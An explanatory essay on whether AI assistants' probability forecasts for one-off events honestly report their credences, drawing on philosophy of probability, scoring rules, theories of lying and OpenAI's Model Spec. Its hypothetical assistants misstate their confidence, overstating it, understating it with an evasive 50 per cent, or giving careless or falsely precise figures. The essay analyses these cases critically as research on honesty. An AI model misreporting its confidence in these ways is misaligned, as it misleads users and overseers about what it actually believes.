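# When an AI assistant gives the probability of a one-off event, is it reporting what it believes?

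## What is a probability for an event that happens only once?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a percentage or as a number from 0 to 1. Weather services have published such forecasts for decades, and insurers and bookmakers rely on them. AI assistants, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, now produce them on request. For example, a user can ask how likely it is that a war will end this year or that a company will go bankrupt. These are unique events, meaning that each happens or fails to happen once, and there is no agreed set of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. Whether an assistant reports honestly when it gives a number for such an event depends on what the number describes, which philosophers and statisticians were debating long before AI assistants existed.

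Suppose two neighbouring countries have spent four years negotiating a treaty on sharing the water of a border river. The text is complete, and the governments have announced that they will sign it by 30 June. In April a user asks an assistant how likely they are to meet that date, and the assistant answers "70 per cent". That figure is a stated probability, the number a model writes when someone asks how likely something is. On 1 July the user will know whether the governments signed, but not whether 70 per cent was the right figure, because it is compatible with either outcome.

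The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three broad concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a claim, a person's degree of confidence in it, and a physical feature of the world that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. Most people who see a percentage think of the physical kind, in particular a frequency.

### Why a frequency gives the treaty no value

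The simplest frequency theory, which the logician John Venn developed in the nineteenth century, defines the probability of an attribute in a class of things as the share of the class's actual members that have the attribute. This works well enough for the sex of newborn children, since there are many births to count. But the water treaty, taken by itself, is a class with one member, so after 30 June the share of signed treaties in that class will be either 1 or 0, not 0.7.

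Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. It affects coins as much as treaties. If someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, however the maker weighted the coin. A second toss does not help much, because the frequency can then only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, every coin tossed an odd number of times is biased.

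Later frequentists turned to imaginary series. They defined the probability of heads as the share that heads would approach if a coin were tossed forever. We can at least imagine that, but for the treaty we would have to imagine the same two governments reaching the same April again and again, with enough variation that they sign in some cases and not in others, and nothing determines how much variation to allow or what kind. Richard von Mises, who gave the theory a strict mathematical form, accepted this limit. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the phrase has no meaning for a million people either, because his series are infinite.

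The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti raised a different objection to the imaginary series. De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, supposed that infant mortality in some country falls year after year towards zero. The frequency of death in the first year then has a limit of zero over the endless series of births. An insurance company pricing policies for the coming years still cannot use zero, because many of the infants it insures will die. The limit belongs to the series as a whole and does not constrain the frequency in any finite part of it, including a single case.

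### Which treaties are like this one?

In practice, a forecaster would use the rate at which similar treaties get signed instead of trying to find the treaty's own probability. Suppose the user looks for such a rate and finds these invented records. Governments that had a complete text and had announced a date signed on time in 54 of 60 cases (90 per cent). Neighbours with an open border dispute, as these two have, signed their water treaties on time in 8 of 20 cases (40 per cent). These two governments met the announced date for 3 of their 5 earlier treaties with each other (60 per cent).

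The treaty belongs to all of these classes, and the records don't show which one to use. This is the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man's chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. Recognizing that the vowels are irrelevant takes knowledge of what affects survival, which the frequencies alone do not provide.

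Narrowing the class to cases that match in every relevant respect can leave too few to give a useful rate. The user could look only at water treaties with a complete text and an announced date, between neighbours with a border dispute and a mixed record of punctuality, but there may be two of those, or none besides the treaty in question. A plain average of the three rates is 63 per cent, but equal weights are also a choice, and one could defend almost any figure between 40 and 90. De Finetti thought the usual advice, to group only events "of the same nature", was so vague that it deserved more distrust than the intuitive notion of probability it was meant to replace.

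According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large number of individual predictions, though they cannot solve it for any one of them. An assistant answering thousands of users might benefit from this, but it doesn't help a user who is asking about a single treaty.

### Tendencies and evidence

The 70 per cent could still describe the treaty itself, without any counting, if probabilities are physical tendencies of a situation to produce a certain outcome. Karl Popper proposed this in 1957 and called the tendencies propensities. He wanted to make sense of quantum mechanics, where physicists speak of the chance that a particular radium atom decays. Some later versions of the theory attach propensities to single occasions, so the state of affairs in April would have a tendency of some definite strength to end in a signature.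 The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that nobody can test claims about such tendencies and called them "metaphysical rather than scientific". Physicists can at least calculate the number for the radium atom from a physical theory, but there is no such theory for a meeting of ministers.

The probability could also be the strength of the evidence for the event. Timothy Williamson holds that a hypothesis has a probability on the present evidence regardless of what anyone believes, much as the clues in a criminal case may point strongly to one suspect while the detectives suspect another. He declines to say how to measure this probability. If the treaty has either a propensity or an evidential probability, the assistant's figure can be a correct or incorrect estimate of it. That does not settle whether the assistant is sincere, because a speaker can sincerely report a mistaken opinion.

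### Probability as a degree of belief

On the subjective reading, a probability is the speaker's credence, a degree of belief in a proposition that can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked this reading out in 1926, and de Finetti made it the centre of his work a few years later. De Finetti wrote in 1931 that "Objective probability never exists", as the statistician Philip Dawid recalled in a lecture (Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*).

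A degree of belief sounds like a private feeling, so both men tied it to action. De Finetti asked what price a person would put on a bet that pays 100 lire if some event occurs. If the price is 30 lire, the person's betting ratio for the event is 0.30. He also required the person to be willing to take either side at that ratio, either paying 30 lire for the bet or accepting 30 lire and promising to pay 100 if the event occurs. Someone who only had to buy could name a price below what they thought the bet was worth, and someone who only had to sell could name one above it. Requiring willingness to do both keeps the price at what the person thinks the bet is worth.

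A speaker with a credence of 0.7 that the governments will sign the treaty by 30 June would regard 70 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if they do. The speaker would want to buy such tickets at 60 cents and sell them at 80. Partly because people sometimes bet in order to mislead, many subjectivists identify the credence with the price a person regards as fair, whether or not that person actually bets.

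On this view, a one-off event can have a probability, because a person can name a fair price for a bet on a treaty as easily as for one on a coin. But the treaty itself no longer determines the number. Two forecasters who have read the same news can hold credences of 0.7 and 0.4 without either breaking a law of probability. De Finetti separated the mathematical question of which betting ratios are consistent from the psychological question of why a person chooses them, and he thought mathematics could not help with the second. Critics find this too permissive. However, it does not imply that all opinions are equally good. Dawid insists that for de Finetti "subjective" never meant "anything goes": a person's description of the world should take full account of what that person knows.

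Ramsey suggested a different role for frequencies, as a standard for judging degrees of belief. He imagined a man who habitually concludes that any yellow toadstool he sees is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for this man to have, Ramsey said, will in general equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. The frequency is a standard for the man's habit, and it applies to a single toadstool only because the habit does. An AI assistant also has forecasting habits, and we can keep score of them.

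### Keeping score

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the most familiar standard, calibration, which is agreement, over many forecasts, between the probability a forecaster states and the share of those events that occur. A forecaster is well calibrated at 30 per cent if it rains on 30 per cent of the days given that chance of rain. This resembles the frequency theory, but Dawid observes that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions or a "true" probability of rain for any given day. The events need to share only the probability the forecaster gave them, so a treaty, a merger and an election can all go into the 70 per cent group.

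Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities come to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the governments sign, the assistant's 70 per cent scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and if they do not, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.

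One forecaster can be better calibrated than another but less accurate. In a small example, two assistants forecast the same ten unique events, and seven of them occur. The first assistant gives all ten events 70 per cent. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The second gives 90 per cent to the seven events that occur and 10 per cent to the three that do not, so its Brier score is 0.01. The second assistant is far more accurate, but its calibration is worse because all the events it put at 90 per cent happened and none of those it put at 10 per cent did. With only ten events, that could easily be luck. Dawid makes the same point with a forecaster who quotes the long-run rate of rain every day and is well calibrated but not much use to anyone.

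Forecasters can be quite badly calibrated. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and when the forecasters had put the chance at 80 per cent or more, it rained about half the time. He proposed his score because forecasters could do better under the scoring schemes of his day by "hedging" or "playing the system" than by writing down what they expected, and he wanted to remove that temptation. Statisticians now call a score like this a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating their real credence.

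A forecaster's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. An assistant that gives a 70 per cent probability to a signature by 30 June must give 30 per cent to there being none by that date. If it says 45 per cent when asked for the probability of no signature, its two figures are incoherent. De Finetti gave the example of a person who sets betting ratios of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 on winning, drawing and losing a match. An opponent can then buy all three bets for 90 lire and collect 100 whatever the result, which is known as a Dutch book. Coherence is a weak requirement, since an assistant that gave 1 per cent to the signature and 99 per cent to its absence would also meet it.

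Calibration and accuracy compare a forecaster's stated probabilities with events, and coherence compares them with each other. A report is honest if the stated probability matches the speaker's credence, even if that credence is a bad one. Checking honesty therefore requires knowing the credence too, and it is far from obvious where to look for it in a language model.

### How a language model comes to write "70"

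A language model, the part of an assistant that produces the text, is a large neural network that computes what might come next in a passage. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in many models "70" is a single token. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called internal activations, for every token. From the final layer's activations, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the network again to get the next one.

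Suppose the text so far is the user's question followed by "The probability is". The network might give a token probability of 0.40 to "70", 0.25 to "65", 0.20 to "60" and 0.15 to "75". A user who reads "70 per cent" has seen one draw from this distribution. One user in four would read "65" instead, and the average over many draws would be 67.5. The 0.40 is the chance that the assistant writes "70", not the chance that the governments sign, and raising it to 0.99 would not make them any more likely to sign.

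Developers can also change how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens, using a setting called temperature. Halving the temperature from its neutral value of 1 squares each token probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which in this example raises "70" from 0.40 to about 0.56. When the temperature is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. An assistant that answers "70 per cent" a hundred times in a row may therefore do so because its temperature is set low.

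Suppose the user now asks for a plain Yes or No, and the network gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.85. This number need not match the 70 that the assistant wrote or the 67.5 that it would write on average, because the passages differ and the network computes its output afresh for each. The 0.85 does look like a forecast about the treaty, and some researchers treat such numbers as forecasts.

Many assistants write out some reasoning before they answer. A model might write that governments usually keep to an announced date, mention the border dispute, and give 70. The network computes each sentence from the text before it, so the final figure depends on which considerations came up along the way, and a run that dwells on the border dispute may end at 55. By the end of the reasoning, the token probability of "70" is often close to 1 because the preceding text strongly implies that answer.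 Any variation in the answer is then visible only when one compares separate runs.

Researchers with access to the network can also record its activations, even before it starts writing its answer. The activations may carry information about the treaty that does not appear in the text. But they are unlabeled lists of several thousand numbers, and working out what they represent is itself a research problem.

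Training determines what the network computes at all these points. In pre-training, developers adjust the network so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a large collection of text. This trains it to match what people wrote, and people who write about negotiations put the chances at 70 per cent far more often than at 71. Developers then train the model further by rewarding some answers over others. Human raters may grade the answers, and if they like caution, the figures will drift towards 50 per cent. Developers can also reward forecasts by their Brier scores, which measure how close the figures are to the outcomes, on questions whose outcomes they already know. Both methods reward the figure that the model writes. Neither compares that figure with a credence inside the network, because raters see only the answer and a Brier score is calculated only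 from the written figure and the outcome.

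## When is a stated probability honest?

Suppose for now that an assistant has credences, as a human adviser does. Its credence that two governments will sign a water treaty by 30 June is 0.4, but it tells the user that the chance is 70 per cent. The governments then sign. The assistant misreported its credence, even though the user may feel well advised and the forecast scored better than 40 per cent would have, with a squared error of 0.09 instead of 0.36.

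The table compares this assistant, A, with three others. A single forecast cannot show whether an assistant is calibrated, so the table also includes an invented record for each one. The record is the number of events that occurred out of 100 earlier ones for which the assistant stated the same probability.

| Assistant | Credence | Stated probability | Treaty signed? | Honest? | Squared error | Earlier events that occurred | Calibrated at that figure? |
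|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 70% | Yes | No | 0.09 | 70 of 100 | Yes |
| B | 0.4 | 40% | Yes | Yes | 0.36 | 70 of 100 | No |
| C | 0.7 | 70% | No | Yes | 0.49 | 70 of 100 | Yes |
| D | 0.9 | 70% | Yes | No | 0.09 | 90 of 100 | No |

Events that A and B think 40 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. A states a figure 30 points higher than its credence, which happens to cancel the error. B reports its credence, so its stated figure is too low. A user who only wants to plan around the treaty is better off with A, but one who wants to know what the assistant thinks, perhaps in order to argue with it, needs B. C has the worst score of the four but did nothing wrong, since three in ten events that are correctly given a 70 per cent chance do not happen. D has a well-founded opinion but states it with less confidence than it has.

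Honesty and accuracy are still connected, because a forecaster expects the smallest squared error when it states its actual credence. If its credence is *c* and it states the probability *q*, the squared error it expects is *c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*², which rearranges to *c*(1 − *c*) + (*q* − *c*)². The choice of *q* doesn't affect the first term. The second is the extra error the forecaster expects from misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *c*. Assistant A expected an error of 0.24 if it said 40 per cent and 0.33 if it said 70. Its actual error was lower than it expected because its credence was poor.

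### What the question asks for

People can also be honest and wrong without stating any number. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a football referee whose linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and he rules accordingly, his ruling is honest but not truthful. Another referee, who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, is also honest when he disregards their correct report and gets the call wrong.

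The definition of honesty behind these examples does not fit a stated probability, though. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the speaker thinks most probable, because they are modelling systems that say "The sun is shining!" rather than systems that give sunshine a probability of 0.6. By that definition, an assistant with a credence of 0.51 that the governments will sign is honest if it says flatly that they will.

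Someone who asks about an uncertain matter may want to know whether the speaker has a belief about it, how likely the speaker thinks each answer is, what value the speaker expects on average, or what the speaker's best guess is. Each reading needs its own definition of an honest answer, so choosing a definition means choosing a reading of the question.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose the user asks how late the signature will be, and the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the governments will sign on time and 0.3 that they will sign exactly ten weeks late, after a summer recess. The assistant might say that it has no belief about the delay, because 0.7 falls short of conviction. It could also report its credences of 0.7 and 0.3, or its best guess, which is no delay. Its expected value is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 weeks, although it is certain that the delay will not be three weeks.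 Any of these answers is honest if the user knows which question the assistant is answering.

"How likely is it that they will sign?" is a fairly clear request for a credence, whereas "Will they sign?" could be a request for a belief or a best guess. Even with the first question, the user may mistake someone else's credence for the assistant's. If an assistant finds a betting market at 70 per cent and gives that figure as its answer, the answer is honest only if the assistant has come to agree with the estimate or says where it came from.

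### Lies and partial beliefs

Philosophers usually define a lie as an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. It is unclear how this applies to a speaker who only doubts what they say. In *Lying and Certainty*, the philosopher Neri Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction while thinking that it probably has none. George does not fully believe that his statement is false, but it is natural to call it a lie.

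Marsili considers two revised definitions of lying from the philosopher Thomas Carson. The first requires the speaker to think the statement at least probably false. If "probably" means a confidence of about 0.75, George is not lying when he is only 60 per cent sure that the weapons do not exist, and Marsili sees no reason to set the threshold that high. Carson's looser definition requires only that the speaker does not believe the statement. This counts people as liars even if they have no opinion about whether what they say is true, though philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, usually call such talk bullshit and not lying. Marsili settles on a condition between these, that a liar asserts something they think more likely to be false than true. George is therefore lying if his credence in the weapons is 0.4. If it is 0.75, his flat statement overstates his confidence and may mislead, but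 it is not a lie.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects that this misses what is wrong with lying. People rely on their credences to get what they want, so a liar who makes a hearer's credence less accurate exposes the hearer to a risk. Krauss defines "expected epistemic damage" as the accuracy the speaker expects a trusting hearer to lose. In his view, a speaker lies only if this damage is greater than zero, and the greater it is, the more the speaker is to blame.

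In Krauss's main example, a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and the hearer has a credence of 0.5. The speaker asserts the claim outright, and the hearer, assuming the speaker is much more confident than that, moves to 0.8. Krauss does not commit to a particular measure of accuracy. If we use squared error, the formula above gives the damage as the square of the hearer's distance from the speaker's credence after the statement, minus the square of that distance before it. Here that is 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. Krauss concludes that this speaker is to blame in just the way that liars are, even though the speaker thought the claim slightly more likely true than false.

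In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili replies with a case in which a lie does no damage. Elmo is already certain that there are no chocolate cookies in the jar. Kermit, who is certain that there are some, tells him that there are none. Kermit has plainly lied, but Elmo's credence was already as inaccurate as it could be and has not changed. Marsili thinks that a definition of lying should first pick out what people ordinarily call lies, and that the 0.51 case is too borderline to decide anything. He suggests that lies are wrong because they break a norm of sincerity, and that most are also wrong as attempts to deceive. He finds Krauss's measure useful for this second wrong, which is proportional to the risk the lie imposes on the hearer.

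In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung drops the threshold and proposes that lying comes in degrees. The degree of a lie is the difference between how strongly the speaker asserts something and how strongly the speaker believes it. Phrases such as "I swear" strengthen an assertion, while phrases such as "I think" weaken it. Jung objects that Krauss's requirement excludes bald-faced lies, which deceive nobody. But Krauss worded the requirement to cover them, since it concerns what would happen to the hearer's accuracy if the hearer trusted the speaker.

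### Applying these accounts to "70 per cent likely"

Someone who says "It is 70 per cent likely that they will sign" has not asserted that they will sign. If we applied Marsili's condition to the claim that they will sign, every honest forecast below 50 per cent would be a lie. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 who says "30 per cent" would be asserting something they think is more likely false than true.

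One solution is to read the sentence as a description of the speaker, equivalent to "my credence is 0.7". Assistant A, whose credence is 0.4, is then lying because it knows the description is false. But a forecaster who rounds a credence of 0.69 to 70 per cent also knows that the description is strictly false, and so would be lying too. Marsili sees the same difficulty with "certainly". If "certainly it will rain" meant "I am certain that it will rain", a speaker who was 90 per cent confident would be sure that the sentence was false and would count as insincere, which seems too harsh.

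He therefore prefers to say that, in most uses of such words, the speaker expresses a degree of belief without describing it. The speaker is insincere if the gap between the degree expressed and the degree held is significant. On this reading, Assistant A's gap is 0.3 and the rounding forecaster's is 0.01, which no reasonable person would mind. Marsili does not say where a gap becomes significant, and a single cut-off for all forecasts would be hard to defend.

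Marsili also thinks that gaps of equal size can differ in seriousness. If a speaker's credence is 0.75, "certainly" overstates it by 0.25 and "perhaps" understates it by about as much, but people are more forgiving of "perhaps". He thinks this is because a speaker who says "perhaps" commits to less, and may even be supposing something instead of asserting it. This excuse is weaker when the speaker gives a number. An assistant that answers "50 per cent" when its credence is 0.75 may sound modest, but it has still given a definite figure that doesn't match its credence.

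Under Krauss's requirement, whether a statement is a lie can depend on what the listener already believes. Suppose Assistant A has a credence of 0.4 but states 0.7, expecting the user to adopt that figure. If the user starts at 0.5, the expected damage is 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08, so the requirement for a lie is met. If the user starts at 0.9, the same false figure brings them closer to the assistant's credence. The expected damage is then 0.3² − 0.5² = −0.16, which is an improvement, so the statement is not a lie. Krauss discusses a similar case, in which a speaker says something they disbelieve to correct an overconfident hearer, and he is willing to accept that it is not a lie.

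Excessive caution is harder for him to handle. An assistant might have a credence of 0.95 but say "50 per cent" to a user who already thinks 50 per cent. The user's credence doesn't change, so the answer does no damage with respect to the treaty and isn't a lie. But the assistant has concealed nearly everything it thought. This worry is realistic because human raters may reward such caution in training.

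Krauss could answer that the damage is to a different belief, the user's belief about the assistant's credence. The user now wrongly believes that the assistant is undecided, whatever they thought about the treaty beforehand. This answer gives the right verdict on the cautious assistant, but it again counts the forecaster who rounds 0.69 to 0.70 as lying.

Jung's proposal treats the strength of an assertion as one quantity, but a forecast has both a stated probability and a degree of commitment to it. "I swear it's 70 per cent" and "maybe 70 per cent, I'm guessing" give the same number with very different degrees of commitment. The proposal seems to suit percentages best, since one can subtract 0.4 from 0.7, but the subtraction leaves out this difference in commitment.

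A stated probability is honest if it matches the speaker's credence, to the precision that the number implies. This test does not depend on what the hearer thought before, and it works as well at 30 per cent as at 70. It does not settle whether a speaker who fails it is lying.

### Careless numbers, mistaken reports and refusals

Assistant A lied if it knew its credence was 40% and said 70% anyway. But it could also have given the wrong number without lying.

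A speaker may give a probability without having thought about the question. Suppose an assistant gives each of twenty different treaties a 70 per cent chance of being signed on time, because forecasts often contain numbers like 70. If it has no credence about any of the treaties, its figures don't misstate its credences, and on Marsili's account it is misleading the user without lying. Krauss mentions a related idea from the philosopher Matthew Benton, that an assertion is negligent if the speaker never considered whether they knew it to be true. Careless forecasts can still score tolerably well, and these twenty will even be calibrated if roughly 70 per cent of announced treaties get signed on time.

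A speaker may also be wrong about their own state of mind. Suppose the assistant's credence, judged by everything else it does, is 0.4, but it tries to report that credence and says 0.7. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* sets self-deception aside and requires only that a liar be insincere "advertently". His reply to Krauss goes a little further and words the condition in terms of what the speaker takes herself to believe. So a speaker who sincerely misreads their own credence is not lying. But the number still doesn't match the credence, so in that sense it is not an honest report, and a user who relies on it to learn what the assistant thinks is as badly misinformed as if the assistant had lied. The remedy differs, because giving a speaker better reasons to be frank may help with lying but won't correct a sincere misreading.

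Finally, an assistant can decline to give a number. If it says "I'd rather not put a figure on it", it doesn't misstate its credence, because it makes no claim about the treaty. But an assistant with a credence of 0.95 is being dishonest if it avoids the question by saying "Nobody can say", because that is a claim. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, covers a similar choice. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a model under confidential instructions never to use the word "delve". When a user asks whether the instructions include that word, OpenAI approves of "Sorry, I can't help with that" and rejects "No", commenting that the assistant "should refuse rather than lie". It allows untruthful answers only as a last resort, when even a refusal would reveal the secret.

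In another example from the same document, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. OpenAI wanted the model to mention that it could not answer in miles, and considered it misleading to give only the figure in kilometres. By the same reasoning, an assistant that answers "How likely is it?" with considerations on each side should add that it is not giving a probability. Otherwise the user may take the even-handed treatment to mean 50 per cent.

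### Decimals, ranges and the word "likely"

An assistant that answers "71.3 per cent" implies that it can tell 71.3 from 71.2. If it would have written 65 or 75 on another run, it cannot, and the decimal is false precision. Scoring rules barely penalise this. If a forecaster's credence is 0.713, rounding to 0.7 worsens the expected Brier score by 0.013², or less than 0.0002, and adding a meaningless decimal to a rough 0.7 has a similarly small effect. So false precision is mainly a fault of honesty, because it misleads the user about how finely the assistant has judged the matter but barely affects accuracy.

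Rounding a probability near 0 or 1 can do harm. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.001 that a dam will fail this year, but says "1 per cent" to avoid using a small fraction. The gap is only 0.009, and its squared-error penalty is less than 0.0001. But if a failure would cost a billion dollars, the user would calculate an expected loss of ten million dollars instead of one million. Whether a gap is significant depends on the user's decision as well as the size of the gap.

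An assistant that gives a range such as "60 to 80 per cent" to avoid false precision could mean several things. It may have no single credence. In that case it might pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the governments sign, sell one only for 80 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. De Finetti rules this out by requiring a single price at which the assistant would either buy or sell. The range might instead describe how much the assistant's answer varies from run to run, or how far it expects to change its mind before June. The user cannot tell from the range alone which of these is meant.

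A wide range such as "between 5 and 95 per cent" is also hardly ever dishonest, because it is consistent with almost any credence. But it is unhelpful, and no one can score it without first picking a number from inside it. The most informative answer is often a single figure with a remark about the evidence behind it. An assistant might have a credence of 0.5 both that a fair coin will land heads and that two little-known governments will sign a treaty, but one news report could change the second credence a lot. If the assistant says "About 50 per cent, and I have very little to go on" about the treaty, the user knows that the estimate could easily change.

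Words are vaguer still. To illustrate his argument, Marsili assigns 0.75 to "probably", 0.6 to "presumably" and 0.5 to "maybe", but he stresses that only their order matters. Someone with a credence of 0.55 and someone with a credence of 0.9 can both say "likely" without misstating anything. If the speaker at 0.55 knows that a user whose own credence is 0.5 will take "likely" to mean about 80 per cent, the expected damage by Krauss's measure is 0.25² − 0.05² = 0.06. That is most of the damage Krauss's speaker did by making a flat assertion with a credence of 0.51. The word was accurate, but the speaker could have prevented the misunderstanding by saying "55 per cent".

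"They may sign" is weaker still, because it is compatible with any credence above zero. An assistant that always talks like this never reports how confident it is, so it will never be caught lying about it.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explained that OpenAI wanted models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. OpenAI organised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

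With that wording, OpenAI is asking for honesty. Assistant B complies because it reports its credence of 0.4 as 40 per cent, even though that credence is poor. Assistant A is better calibrated but does not comply. The closest OpenAI comes to demanding accuracy is under a different value, care, which Newsroom America describes as including "doing work people can rely on". Neither phrase mentions calibration, but a user who plans around a forecast can hardly rely on it if the probabilities are bad, however sincere they are.

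Even as a standard of honesty, the phrase about uncertainty can be read weakly, so that a model meets it just by listing the topics it is uncertain about. Assistant A would pass on that reading, because it is uncertain about the treaty and "70 per cent" conveys this. Its misreport violates the standard only if the phrase also covers how uncertain the model is.

The 2025 version included an example that points towards the stricter reading, though OpenAI wrote it for a section on medical, legal and financial advice. A user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejected the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", which states a diagnosis as fact, and approved one that mentioned many possible causes and gave a sudden drop in blood pressure as the typical one. The approved reply expresses roughly the right degree of confidence, but in words rather than a number, so a model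 could give it with a credence of 0.6 or 0.9.

Examples matter a good deal because a general instruction to be truthful about uncertainty does not settle how to round, when to give a range or whether a cautious 50 per cent is acceptable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of OpenAI's Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). He also contrasted OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that its competitor Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. Assistant A would fail by either standard, whether a rule against misstating one's confidence or a disposition to be candid. Checking compliance with both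 approaches still requires knowing the model's credence.

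## Does a language model have a credence to report?

Suppose a strike has closed a port. On Monday a user asks an assistant how likely the strike is to end by Friday, and the assistant answers "70 per cent". To check whether this is an honest report, we need a credence to compare it with. There are four obvious places to look for one, and in this example each gives a different number.

| Candidate | How an observer gets it | Chance that the strike ends by Friday |
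|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Ask the model to reason briefly and then answer Yes or No, and record the probability of "Yes" at that point in one run | 0.9 |
| Share of samples | Repeat this 100 times and count the runs that end in "Yes" | 0.6 |
| Quantity in the activations | Apply a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations | 0.7 |
| Disposition to act | Let the model manage a cargo that loses $10,000 if the port stays shut, and find that it will pay up to $5,000 for a detour | 0.5 |

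The answer is honest if the credence is the value the probe reads. It is 20 points too high if the credence is the value the model acts on, and 20 points too low if the credence is the token probability. If matching any one of the candidates were enough, answers of 50, 60 and 90 per cent would also have passed, and the test would hardly ever catch a dishonest forecast. The tester therefore has to choose which quantity counts as the credence before seeing the answer, and needs a reason for the choice.

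The token probability and the share of samples are more closely related than they look. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, use language models as stand-ins for shoppers choosing, for example, between two brands of nappies. They record the token probabilities where the model names a brand and rescale them so that the brands' probabilities add up to 1. They call the result "model belief", though they take no position on whether models have beliefs.

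They prove that the average of this quantity over many runs equals the share of runs in which the model picks the brand, if the program draws tokens at their unaltered probabilities. Within a run, the chance of picking a brand is its rescaled token probability, given the text so far. The average of that chance over all the texts the model might have written is the overall chance. In the port example, the model might discuss a new mediator in half the runs, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.9, and a failed vote in the other half, giving it 0.3. The average is 0.6, so about 60 runs in 100 end in "Yes". This agreement follows from arithmetic, so it isn't evidence that either number is a credence. The model also has nothing at stake in its "choice", which is only the word it writes.

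### Keeling and Street's three questions

Researchers often write that a model is, say, 75 per cent confident of an answer. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that researchers generally mean this literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have such credences, and that present methods may well fail to measure them.

Researchers who attribute "confidence" about films or medicine to a model don't seem to mean token probabilities, which concern only which token comes next. Keeling and Street argue that many of these researchers mean more than that the model produces useful numbers, which developers can adjust until they are well calibrated. These researchers say they want honest models, and they distinguish an honest model from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. That distinction makes sense only if they think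 the model has a confidence of its own.

It is hard to settle whether language models have credences. Many economists treat a credence as a construct derived from a person's consistent choices, but Keeling and Street think researchers who study language models mean a real mental state that helps cause behaviour. A model's own reports are weak evidence for such a state, because a network trained to reproduce human language would write as if it had credences whether or not it did. A better argument is that credences would explain what models can do. For example, if a model can find its way around a simulated place by typing "move left" and "move right", and can then describe the place, it may have degrees of confidence about the layout.

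Keeling and Street object to this argument because statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the model's activations contain information about truth. But a state other than belief could carry that information. A probe would work just as well if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements. And a belief-like state might only mark statements as true or false, without degrees, in which case "70 per cent" would not correspond to any degree of belief.

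Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answer a blunter form of this scepticism, that a model knows nothing because it only predicts sequences. They object that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced humans who track the truth. A network could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. This shows that models could have credences, which Keeling and Street already grant.

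Keeling and Street also argue against the methods used to measure a model's credence. A stated probability is only one draw, so whether it matches the credence is partly a matter of chance. Repeating the question reduces the role of chance, but the answers then depend on the user's settings. A low temperature, or a rule that draws only from the few most likely tokens, makes the answers more uniform however unsure the model is. Keeling and Street think researchers can avoid these distortions by drawing tokens at their unaltered probabilities, but they still see no reason to assume that the spread of answers reflects a credence.

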